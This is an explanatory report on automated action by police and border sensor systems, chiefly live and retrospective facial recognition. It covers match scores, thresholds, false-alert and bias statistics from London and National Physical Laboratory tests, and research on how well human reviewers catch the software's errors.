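# Automated action by sensor networks, biometric systems and AI-run infrastructure without human review

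## How does a sensor reading become an action against a person?

Police forces, border agencies, shops, schools and utilities use networks of cameras, microphones and other sensors to pick out a person or an event and prompt a response, often within a minute. The response might be a police stop, a locked door or a fine. Many of these systems have a human checkpoint, where a person must decide whether to act on the system's output. In an automated action, the consequence follows directly from the output, without a human checkpoint. Many systems fall between the two because the person nominally in charge has little time or reason to disagree with the output.

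Police have long used biometrics and sensors. The first UK conviction on fingerprint evidence dates from 1902, as the Home Office notes in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), and British police have had a national tool for searching stored face images since 2014. In the United States, ShotSpotter installed its first gunshot sensors in Redwood City, California, in 1996, according to AP's *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*. AI has greatly increased how much can be monitored without a person looking. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that in a trial from June to October 2026, cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces, more than any team of officers could have checked against photographs, and that the scans led to 292 alerts and 122 arrests.

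### One passenger, one camera

For example, a passenger might walk off a ferry at a British port where Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that pursues immigration offences, is running live facial recognition. The system compares the face of everyone who passes a camera, as they pass, with a watchlist of people under deportation orders and people wanted on warrant for immigration crimes. The passenger is not on the watchlist, but she looks rather like someone who is.

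In the first step, capture, the camera films a stretch of walkway. The images are good enough to use in only part of that space, which Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) calls the zone of recognition. Rain, glare, a head covering or a glance at the floor can all spoil the image. In the next step, detection, software finds the human faces in each video frame but does not yet identify whose they are.

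The third step turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that software computes from a face or fingerprint so that it can be compared with another. A neural network computes the template. *ArcFace* (2018), for example, describes a well-known method of training such a network on many photographs of each of many people. The network maps each photograph to a point on the surface of a sphere with far more than three dimensions. Training reduces the angle between photographs of the same person and increases the angle between photographs of different people. ArcFace also adds a fixed margin to the angle between a photograph and the centre of its own person's cluster, so the photograph has to be closer to that centre than to any other by at least the margin. Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers in a template, so no number is set aside for a feature such as the length of the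 nose.

Templates also belong to one algorithm. If the agency changes its software, it has to compute the whole watchlist again from the original photographs.

Fourth is comparison. The software takes the passenger's template u and each watchlist template v, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

s = u·v / (|u||v|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The result is the similarity score, which is 1 for two templates pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Commercial products may calculate or scale the score differently, but the same logic applies.

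This example uses templates of two numbers to show the arithmetic, though real templates contain hundreds. The passenger's template is (3, 4), and the watchlist has two entries, A at (4, 3) and B at (12, 5).

- Against A, the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so s = 24/25 = 0.96. The angle is about 16 degrees.
- Against B, the dot product is 3×12 + 4×5 = 56 and the lengths are 5 and 13, so s = 56/65, or about 0.86. The angle is just over 30 degrees.

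The fifth step is the alert, which the system raises when s is at or above a threshold t. With t set at 0.90, the passenger triggers an alert for A but not for B. With the same scores, she would trigger both alerts at 0.85 and neither at 0.97. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) leaves the choice of threshold to the police and explains that a lower one finds more wanted people but also wrongly flags more of everyone else.

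The score of 0.96 compares two lists of numbers and does not mean there is a 96% chance that the passenger is A. That chance also depends on how many innocent travellers resemble somebody on the watchlist and on whether A is anywhere near the port that day, and the formula includes neither.

The last stage is action. Immigration Enforcement's own account of the technology also has six stages, but it begins with compiling the watchlist and ends at the match, so it leaves out what happens to the passenger next. An officer compares her picture with A's and makes what the policy calls an adjudication, a human assessment of whether to approach her. If the operator can see from the two images that she is someone else, the agency records a false alert and she never hears about it. If an officer discovers the mistake only after stopping her, it becomes a "confirmed false alert".

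### Checking one identity, or searching for one

Phones and passport gates use the same mathematics for a much easier task called one-to-one verification, in which a person claims an identity and the software compares their face with one stored image. The ferry passenger, who had not claimed an identity, went through a one-to-many search, in which the software compares one face with every entry on a list.

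Searching a watchlist differs from unlocking a phone partly because it involves far more comparisons. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes typical datasets of several hundred to a few thousand entries. If 10,000 people walk past a camera with a 2,000-person watchlist, the software makes 20 million comparisons, nearly all of them between different people. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly scores as a match. A rate that would be excellent for a phone can still produce a small but steady number of false alerts at a railway station. The errors also have different consequences, since a phone that rejects its owner is a nuisance, but a false match in a search flags a stranger as someone on the watchlist.

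Live facial recognition, the kind in the ferry case, is one of three kinds of police search. The UK government counts at least 13 forces in England and Wales that have used it, although the Home Office consultation published the same day gives the number as ten.

Retrospective facial recognition means searching a stored image of an unknown person against a database after the event. Police take a still from a shop or doorbell camera and compare it with custody photographs. They run more than 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database alone. The search usually returns a list of the most similar images, which a trained operator reviews before passing any likely match to an investigator for further checks. This gives people more time than they have with a live camera. However, unless the software also applies a similarity cut-off, the list will always rank someone first,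 even if the person in the footage is not in the database.

In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone to photograph a person and find out who they are. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use it on people who cannot or will not give a name. The officer is already with the person when the result arrives, so a wrong result can immediately affect how the officer treats them.

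### The same chain with other sensors

Most of these steps also work for biometrics other than faces if the detector is replaced. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) applies the ArcFace method to heartbeats, producing templates of 512 or 1,024 numbers. *TEMPEST* (2026) identifies drivers by finding the enrolled driver whose template is nearest by cosine distance.

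A plate reader finds the number plate in a picture, converts it to text and checks whether the text exactly matches an entry in a list of wanted plates. If the reader mistakes a B for an 8, it can produce an exact match for the wrong car. The alert also applies to the vehicle, regardless of who is driving it.

Gun-detection cameras use software trained on images of firearms instead of a watchlist. The software scores how strongly part of a frame resembles a firearm, and this score serves the same purpose as the similarity score. ZeroEyes (2026) sells such a system for use on customers' existing security cameras and stresses that it does no facial recognition. Another group of tools, which the Home Office calls inferential, looks for behaviour. The Home Office gives the example of software that monitors live CCTV at a known suicide spot and alerts a police station when someone repeatedly paces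 the area.

Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones instead of cameras. The usual density is 15 to 20 sensors per square mile, according to *Police Technology* from ICJIA, Illinois's criminal justice research agency. Sound travels roughly 340 metres per second, so if a bang reaches one sensor half a second before another, its source is about 170 metres closer to the first. Each pair of sensors narrows the source to a curve on the map, and the curves cross at its location. Software then classifies the sound. This is the hard part because fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters can resemble gunfire. In the ShotSpotter system, a human reviewer listens before the alert goes out. SoundThinking, the company that now sells the system, says in its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* that the whole process takes under 60 seconds. A description from the City of San Francisco (2021) gives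 45 seconds, but it follows the company's wording so closely that it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

A machine can also carry out the resulting action. SoundThinking advertises connections through which a gunfire alert can aim and zoom nearby cameras, enter police dispatch systems and supply data to drones.

### Ambient and embedded sensing

Ambient sensing means sensing built into the surroundings, so that a person comes within range just by being there, whereas they would have to seek out a fingerprint scanner. After a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police plan to fix live facial recognition cameras to street furniture such as lampposts across London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026, Computer Weekly reported. Officers will monitor the cameras remotely, and the force says it will activate them only during deployments with officers present. This restriction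 is a policy choice, since the hardware would work just as well without it.

Embedded sensing means sensing built into a device, often with the AI model running on the device itself. Security Informed describes a gun-detection product from the camera company Eagle Eye Networks that runs a quick first analysis on site, sends images of possible guns to a larger model in the cloud, and then shows them to a trained specialist. On-site processing saves time and avoids sending hours of footage of empty corridors over the network, but the larger model and the specialist see only what the smaller on-site model flags.

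### Where a person can step in

A human check can happen at three points in the chain, the earliest being before the alert is released. ZeroEyes sends each detection to its own operations centre, where military and police veterans look at the image first. According to AP, ShotSpotter relied on local emergency dispatchers and police to review possible gunshots until it added its own reviewers in 2011. One of its employees told a court hearing that the reviewers were there because the system "doesn't have an ear to listen." Omnilert's *Human Foundation of AI Gun Detection Systems* points out that some customers use their own security staff or hire a monitoring firm. A school's own guard may recognise the drama club's prop rifle, which a reviewer several states away can't do.

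A checkpoint can also come between the alert and the action, as the adjudication at the ferry port does. British Transport Police forbid any action based on an alert alone, and the Western Australian Police Force states that an alert is not by itself grounds for arrest. These are the forces' own rules, though the UK government intends to replace the current patchwork with a statutory framework, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

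The last point at which a person can review the decision is on appeal, after the fine has arrived or the payment has stopped. This is much the weakest point for preventing harm, since the harm has already happened. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), treats oversight during operation as the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. It also notes that people may not know a system made a decision about them, and nobody appeals against a decision they don't know about. Appeals also depend on records. Immigration Enforcement deletes the personal data from an alert within 24 hours, which protects privacy but makes it harder for a passenger to complain a week later. The Western Australian force keeps alert details where a complaint requires them.

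At whatever stage they work, reviewers normally see only the matches that the software passed on, and nobody checks the faces that scored below the threshold. Their review can weed out false alerts, but it can't find a wanted person whom the system failed to flag.

The people at these points also have different powers. The usual terms for these differences come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), weapons supervised by an operator who can override them (on the loop) and weapons that need no human input (out of the loop). *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still uses much the same terms for automated processes generally.

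Suppose a shop door can lock when a camera matches a customer to a list of suspected thieves. With a guard in the loop, the door stays open until the guard presses a button. With a guard on the loop, it locks after five seconds unless the guard cancels. With nobody in the loop, it locks at once. If the guard is helping another customer and misses the alert, the first door stays open, but the second may lock an innocent customer in, just as the third would. A power to interrupt protects people only while somebody is paying attention and has time to use it. Locking the second door is also an automated action, because nobody has to decide before it happens.

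Human Rights Watch similarly counted on-the-loop weapons systems as fully autonomous where human supervision was so limited that it amounted to none. Human control can also be absent in practice when a guard's approval is compulsory. If he presses the button every time the light comes on, the door behaves as it would without him. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

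## How often are the alerts wrong?

A guard who approves every alert does little harm if the alerts are almost always right. The number of wrong alerts from a face recognition system depends mainly on how many people pass the camera, how long the watchlist is and how often the software mistakes one person for another.

If N people pass and the list has W entries, the software makes N × W comparisons. With a false match rate of f:

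expected false alerts ≈ N × W × f

The result is approximate because somebody who resembles two people on the list counts twice, which hardly matters while errors are rare.

Suppose the station in the earlier example makes its 20 million comparisons every day. If f is one in a million, it gets 20 false alerts a day. If f is one in 60 million, it gets one every three days. One in 60 million is realistic. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the live system that police use in London and South Wales for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. At a threshold of 0.6, about one passer-by in 6,000 set off a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000, and about one in 60,000 did with a watchlist of 1,000. Both results work out to about one false match per 60 million comparisons.

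That rate is an average, and the risk varies widely from person to person. At a threshold of 0.6, only seven of the roughly 400 volunteers in the test had any false matches, even against 178,000 photographs, and at 0.62 only one did. Most people will never set off a false alert, but a few with common-looking faces may do so repeatedly.

### London's record

The annual report on live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police covers 203 deployments from September 2024 to September 2025. The system scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and officers made 962 arrests. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force gave its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of all alerts, the rate is 0.48%, about 1,500 times as high.

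Both percentages are correct. The chance that the camera will mistakenly flag a commuter who isn't on the watchlist is 0.0003%, or about one in 315,000 each time she passes. The chance that an alert has flagged the wrong person is 0.48%, or about one in 208. An officer looking at an alert needs the second figure. If he used the first, he would be far too confident that the camera had flagged the right person.

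Alerts in London used to be much less reliable. SW Londoner, a local news site, calculated from deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on only a few alerts, since 87.5% is seven out of eight, but the software has improved. According to Mansfield, an earlier version found about 72% of the people on the watchlist who walked past and wrongly flagged one passer-by in 1,000, even with watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000 people.

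The Metropolitan Police told the campaign group Statewatch that its next annual report would come out around October 2026, but on 19 November its web page for these documents still had the 2025 report as the latest. The rows of the force's running log of every deployment, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), add up to 295 deployments up to 16 October, with 4,646,590 faces, 2,878 alerts, 17 false alerts and 1,496 arrests. False alerts were 0.0004% of faces and 0.59% of alerts. Both rates were slightly worse than the year before, but with so few false alerts the change could easily be chance.

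The log lists about 50 more alerts as true but "unconfirmed". Even if all of these were false, only 2.3% of alerts would have been wrong.

In the log, the running total of faces scanned passed 1.7 million on 17 April 2026, and by then officers had made 444 arrests. By the end of April, the totals were 1,942,203 faces and 505 arrests. Statewatch's *England* (2026) gives 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026. That arrest figure seems to be missing a digit, and it makes the technology look much less productive.

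### When few wanted people walk past

London's alerts are mostly right partly because so many people on the watchlist walk past the cameras. The police choose busy crime hotspots and use a long watchlist. In 2024–25 there were about 657 correct alerts and 3.2 false ones per million faces.

Suppose a much larger network scanned 100 million faces a month with the same error rate per face. It would produce about 318 false alerts a month, or ten a day. If the crowds contained the same share of wanted people as London's, it would also produce some 66,000 correct alerts. More people would be wrongly flagged, but each alert would be as reliable as before.

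If the error rate were the same as in London but only three sought people passed per million faces, the software would raise 3.2 false alerts per million. Even if it found all three sought people, about half of the alerts officers received would be wrong. A commuter's risk of being wrongly flagged would still be one in 315,000.

This happens only when the watchlist is long and most of the people on it are somewhere else, such as when a national list is used in a small town. A list of a dozen names would also lead to few correct matches, but by the formula it would produce very few false alerts too.

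By June 2026, a British Transport Police trial at London stations had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The error rate per face was almost the same as on London's streets, yet every alert was wrong. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the cameras. One false alert is far too few to estimate an error rate. The lack of correct alerts among so many faces is better evidence, and suggests that hardly anyone on the watchlist was using those stations or that the cameras missed them.

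### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people, because the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap. For example, a blurred picture of the right person can score lower than a sharp picture of a lookalike.

The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off for the software behind the national retrospective search (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). Testers ran thousands of searches with photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 images. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in some searches but not in others, where any result above the threshold had to be wrong.

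| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

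Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes all the false results in this test, but the system misses about seven more of every 100 people who are in the database. At 0.70, it finds fewer than one more person in 100 than at 0.80, and it returns the wrong person in a third of the searches for people who are not in the database.

These scores are specific to this product, so the 0.8 threshold here can't be compared with the 0.6 or 0.64 in London's live system, which comes from a different company.

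A small change in the threshold also makes a large difference to the live system's false alerts. In 2026 the Metropolitan Police have run it at 0.64, with watchlists of mostly 17,000 to 19,000 people. It has made over 80 billion comparisons and produced 17 false alerts, or about one false match in five billion comparisons. In Mansfield's test, the rate at 0.6 was one in 60 million. If that rate held on London's streets, the same faces and watchlists would have produced about 1,400 false alerts, and roughly a third of all alerts would have been wrong. This comparison is rough because the crowds and watchlists differ from those in the test, but the threshold probably accounts for much of the gap.

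A higher threshold can also make the software miss more of the people it is looking for, and these misses are harder to count. In Mansfield's test, the software recognised 89% of the sought people who passed the camera at a threshold of 0.6, so it would have recognised at most 89% at 0.64. He could measure this only because he had put volunteers into the crowd and knew when they walked by. In a real deployment, nobody knows how many wanted people passed without an alert. Crowding lowered the recognition rate because taller people hid shorter ones from the camera. The software recognised volunteers under 20 83% of the time, partly because the youngest all came on the busiest day.

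### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25 were Black. The force's report, quoted in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, called this "a very small sample size" and said any imbalance was not statistically significant.

A small sample can still be statistically significant if it is lopsided enough. Here, significance depends on what share of the people passing the cameras were Black. If the share was 30%, eight or more Black people out of ten would happen by chance about once in 600 tries, and at 40% about once in 80. The result stops being significant at the usual 5% level only if the share was roughly half. In the 2021 census, about 13.5% of Londoners were Black, and no borough came near half.

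The crowds scanned differ from the resident population, and police don't use the cameras equally across London. Over half of the city's deployments were in areas with a larger share of Black residents than the London average, according to research by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly (2026). Software mostly confuses people of the same ethnic group and sex, so a watchlist with many Black men on it exposes Black men in the crowd to more near-misses, even if the algorithm treats everyone alike. The eight false alerts therefore don't prove that the algorithm is biased, though the effect on the person stopped is the same whether the fault lay in the software, the watchlist or the choice of street. But the police's statistical defence holds only if the crowd was very unusual.

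The force's other defence is Mansfield's test. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the Metropolitan Police cites NPL's finding that the system is accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, which are at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. At 0.64, however, the test produced no false alerts, so every group's rate was zero. The test compared about 400 people with 178,000 photographs, which makes some 71 million pairs. London's false match rate at that threshold is about one in five billion pairs, so the test was far too small to detect such rare errors, let alone show how they divide between groups.

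At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the test produced enough errors to compare groups, and significantly more Black volunteers had false matches than Asian or White volunteers. The test could not show whether this pattern continues at 0.64, and London's ten cases are better evidence on that question. The 2026 log doesn't give the ethnicity of the 17 people wrongly flagged since January. Adding that information to the data on the ten would do much to settle the question.

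### The bias in the national database

There is no such doubt about the retrospective tool. In the table above, at a threshold of 0.80, it gave a wrong result in 0.04% of searches for White volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false matches, but the software then misses some racial groups more often than others. At that setting it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

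The people at risk in a retrospective search are those whose custody photographs come up, since they may become suspects. Which people come up also depends on whom the police search for. NPL calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the wrong top results if police searched for all groups equally, but 9% if searches followed the pattern of arrests.

The Home Office published these findings in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) attributes the bias to "a limited set of circumstances" and says that two people check every possible match. It does not give the threshold that police use, but says that at this setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In NPL's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below reach that rate, and at those thresholds the differences between groups are large. The real database, with some 19 million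 images, is also about a hundred times bigger than the test one. By the same arithmetic as before, a search of it at 0.80 would return nearly three wrong candidates on average.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces complained that a stricter match threshold produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied for a return to the biased setting. The stricter threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%, and the National Police Chiefs' Council reversed it after a month, according to Briefly's summary of the same report. Some of the lost matches must have been correct, particularly those from poor CCTV stills, which score lower than the clear photographs in NPL's test. But raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 in that test reduced correct results by only seven percentage points,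 so a fall of 42 points suggests that many of the lost matches were of little value.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about the bias only in late November 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Better software, and how far the tests go

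Part of the problem was that the national tool ran a 2020 version of its software, which the maker had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia and planned to test it in operation in early 2026.

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports that the replacement made no mistakes on the same photographs when its threshold was set between 3052 and 3981 on the product's scale. It found every person who was in the database and returned nobody who wasn't. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At 7727, for instance, the software found 97% of Asian volunteers and 93% of Black ones. This is a big improvement on the old tool, but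 the test again used 401 people, good photographs and a database one hundredth the size of the real one. Software with a flawless score under those conditions could still make a fair number of errors at 25,000 searches a month.

NPL has also tested a second live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, with watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000. It used thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, again on the product's own scale. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. The published summary does not include this finding for 50.

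The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests on a much larger scale. Because different products' scores aren't directly comparable, it typically sets each product's threshold to give the same false positive rate, then counts how many people each one misses. In the latest round, Idemia came first in every mugshot category, including a search of 12 million identities, and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its previous 2025 entry, according to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*. It was also in the top tier for keeping false positive rates similar across groups. In Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*, an Idemia executive claims the company also ranked first for accuracy and fairness in 2024.

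A vendor chose these results to advertise, and a ranking doesn't show how often the software is wrong. Still, they fit NPL's finding that the best current software is far better than what British police were using in 2025. The tests used mugshots and border photographs rather than images from a camera above a crowded pavement, so the results are a better guide to retrospective searches than to live ones.

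### The stop of Shaun Thompson

In February 2024 a live facial recognition camera in London wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker who campaigns against knife crime. SW Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he showed them several identity documents. He told the BBC that the stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and Big Brother Watch brought a legal challenge to the force's policy, which failed in 2026.

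The person on the watchlist was reportedly his brother. The software has trouble telling relatives apart, and no sensible threshold eliminates the problem. NPL's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and the scores between them were as high as those between two photographs of one person. The retrospective tool still distinguished them because each twin's own photograph scored higher. If a watchlist included only one twin, there would be no better match for the other, who could set off an alert every time he walked past.

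The police report much shorter stops than Thompson's half hour for the ten false alerts of 2024–25. Officers did not stop four of those people at all and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. None was arrested. The five-minute figure comes from the police and covers only the length of the conversations, not what they were like. Mistaken matches in the United States have had much worse consequences, including arrests.

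### What the field figures leave out

In these figures, an alert is correct if the camera recognised the right person, whether or not the police had reason to arrest them. Fewer than half of the alerts in 2024–25 led to an arrest, which is why Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the list because a court had put conditions on them, and officers stopped them to check that they were complying. One, a registered sex offender, went to prison after officers found him using a private browsing app. Others had done nothing new. It is fair to question whether stopping them was worthwhile, but the false alert rate does not measure that.

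A 2025 study in *Data & Policy*, led by the University of Birmingham, compared live facial recognition trials by British and European police. The researchers described the testing as a "Wild West", the Law Gazette reported. Karen Yeung, one of the researchers, said the trials had failed to consider the systems' social effects "or to generate clear evidence of the operational benefits". Counting faces and alerts can't show whether people avoid a street with cameras on it, or whether the officers beside the van would have caught as many suspects some other way.

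The police usually answer such criticism by pointing to arrests. The Metropolitan Police say they have made more than 2,100 with the technology since the start of 2024, that more than 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned, and that it saves officers' time. Of the 962 arrests in the 2025 report, 549 were of people wanted by the courts, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. These are real results, but they are not compared with those of the same number of officers working without cameras.

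The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests during a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, and a 10.5% fall in local crime from the year before. The force also claimed one false alert from almost half a million faces. Statewatch doubted that claim because the full evaluation was unpublished, but the deployment log supports it for at least the second half of the trial. From January to March 2026, the log shows one false alert in about 262,000 faces at the Croydon site. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence, since it compares one town centre with itself a year earlier, and crime there could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the cameras.

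## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Police forces and border agencies usually answer worries about false alerts by saying that a person checks each one before anybody acts. That check depends on people's ability to tell strangers apart, which is surprisingly poor. People can easily recognise a friend in a bad photograph, but they find it hard to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. The average person gets this wrong 20% to 30% of the time (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023, *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*).

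### Picking from a list of lookalikes

A retrospective search makes the task even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to compare passport application photographs with more than a million Australian passport pictures. For each application, they kept the eight faces that the software ranked highest. In half of these lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

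The 48 untrained participants were right 47.6% of the time. The 24 passport officers, who check such lists daily, scored 48.1%. Seven specialist facial examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. Half of the lists didn't contain the applicant, so somebody who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, more than the passport officers, but would never have caught a fraudster.

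The officers had been in the job for 8.2 years on average, and experience made no difference to their accuracy. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Passport officers also make mistakes when they compare a photograph with a live person. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that they accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else, and did no better than students.

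The lists were difficult partly because software searching a million photographs finds much closer lookalikes than researchers picking faces by hand from a small collection. Researchers had picked the non-matching faces by hand in an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, where people choosing from ten photographs were wrong 30% of the time. The age of the applicants' older photographs explains some of the extra errors, but not the mistakes on lists where the applicant was absent.

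Participants were also slightly more accurate when the applicant was not white (52% against 48%), the reverse of the usual finding. This may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had fewer close lookalikes to offer for other applicants.

The benefits of better software and human review probably don't simply add up, because a better algorithm or a higher threshold removes the obvious mistakes first. The false alerts that remain involve strangers who really look like the person on the watchlist, and a reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of those.

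### Seeing the verdict first

An officer reviewing a live facial recognition alert knows, before comparing the two faces, that the software has reported a match. This makes automation bias more likely, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it.

To measure the effect, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers and excluded 33 who got pairs of celebrity faces wrong. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

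| | No label | Labelled "same person" | Labelled "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, and volunteers answered "same" | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Different people, but volunteers answered "same" | 19% | 25% | 17% |

There are two ways a label could cause more false matches. It could make people worse at telling faces apart, perhaps by distracting them, or it could make them readier to answer "same". Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the viewer some impression of likeness, and that the viewer answers "same" when the impression passes a personal cut-off. This works much like the software's threshold. If H is the share of true matches accepted and F the share of false ones accepted, then

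ability to tell faces apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

cut-off: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means a sharper eye, and a lower c means a greater readiness to answer "same".

- With the label "same person", z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d′ is 1.25 and c is about 0.05.
- With the label "different people", z(0.66) is 0.41 and z(0.17) is −0.95, so d′ is 1.36 and c is 0.27.

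The small difference in d′ is within the margin of error, but the difference in c is not. The volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but they needed less evidence to be convinced. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had found that overruling a wrong label is harder than deciding without one, and suspected that labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues' result counts against that explanation and suggests that telling reviewers to look harder wouldn't solve the problem.

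The effect was fairly small, at six more false matches per 100 pairs than with no label. It could well be larger at work, where the software is usually right and reviewers know it. It also grows when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on the algorithm's decision when the faces were masked.

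### What officers did in London

In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed police officers who, unlike survey volunteers, had to judge matches before a suspect walked away. The researchers sat in the control rooms during six test deployments between June 2018 and February 2019, in which the software produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 alerts as not credible and accepted 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom the software had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

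The Metropolitan Police attacked the findings, as Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The headline figure is open to criticism because it comes from dividing the eight confirmed matches by all 42 alerts. That counts the 16 people officers never approached and the four they lost as errors, though nobody checked who they were. Among the 22 people whose identity officers did check, the software was wrong 64% of the time.

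By the same figures, officers caught at most 53% of the false alerts. If all 16 rejections were correct, they caught 16 of at least 30. The true share may be lower, because the control room's rejections weren't always right. In one case it dismissed an alert, but officers on the street stopped the person anyway and found that the person was wanted.

The officers accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third deployment, when the software had matched a passer-by to a much older woman. Briefings had stressed that an alert alone was never enough, but at one of them an officer also called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

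Time pressure made human review worse. At Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a flagged person would reach them within seconds. Control-room staff sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding, and each time officers there tried to stop the person. At one deployment, the rule was to intervene when control-room staff disagreed. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene".

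A slightly higher threshold would have screened out more of the system's mistakes than the officers did. In the similarity scores that Fussey and Murray list for the four deployments in Soho and Romford, all nine people wrongly stopped scored 0.60 or less, and six of the eight correctly identified scored 0.61 or more. With the threshold at 0.61 instead of 0.55, police would have stopped none of the nine and missed two of the eight. That threshold is chosen in hindsight from only 17 cases, but the force's later record is consistent with it. False alerts have become rare with newer software and a higher threshold.

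The officers' performance has not obviously improved as much. Police stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, and these people may have been closer lookalikes than those flagged in 2018, but there is no sign here that officers catch nearly all of the system's mistakes.

### When the software is nearly always right

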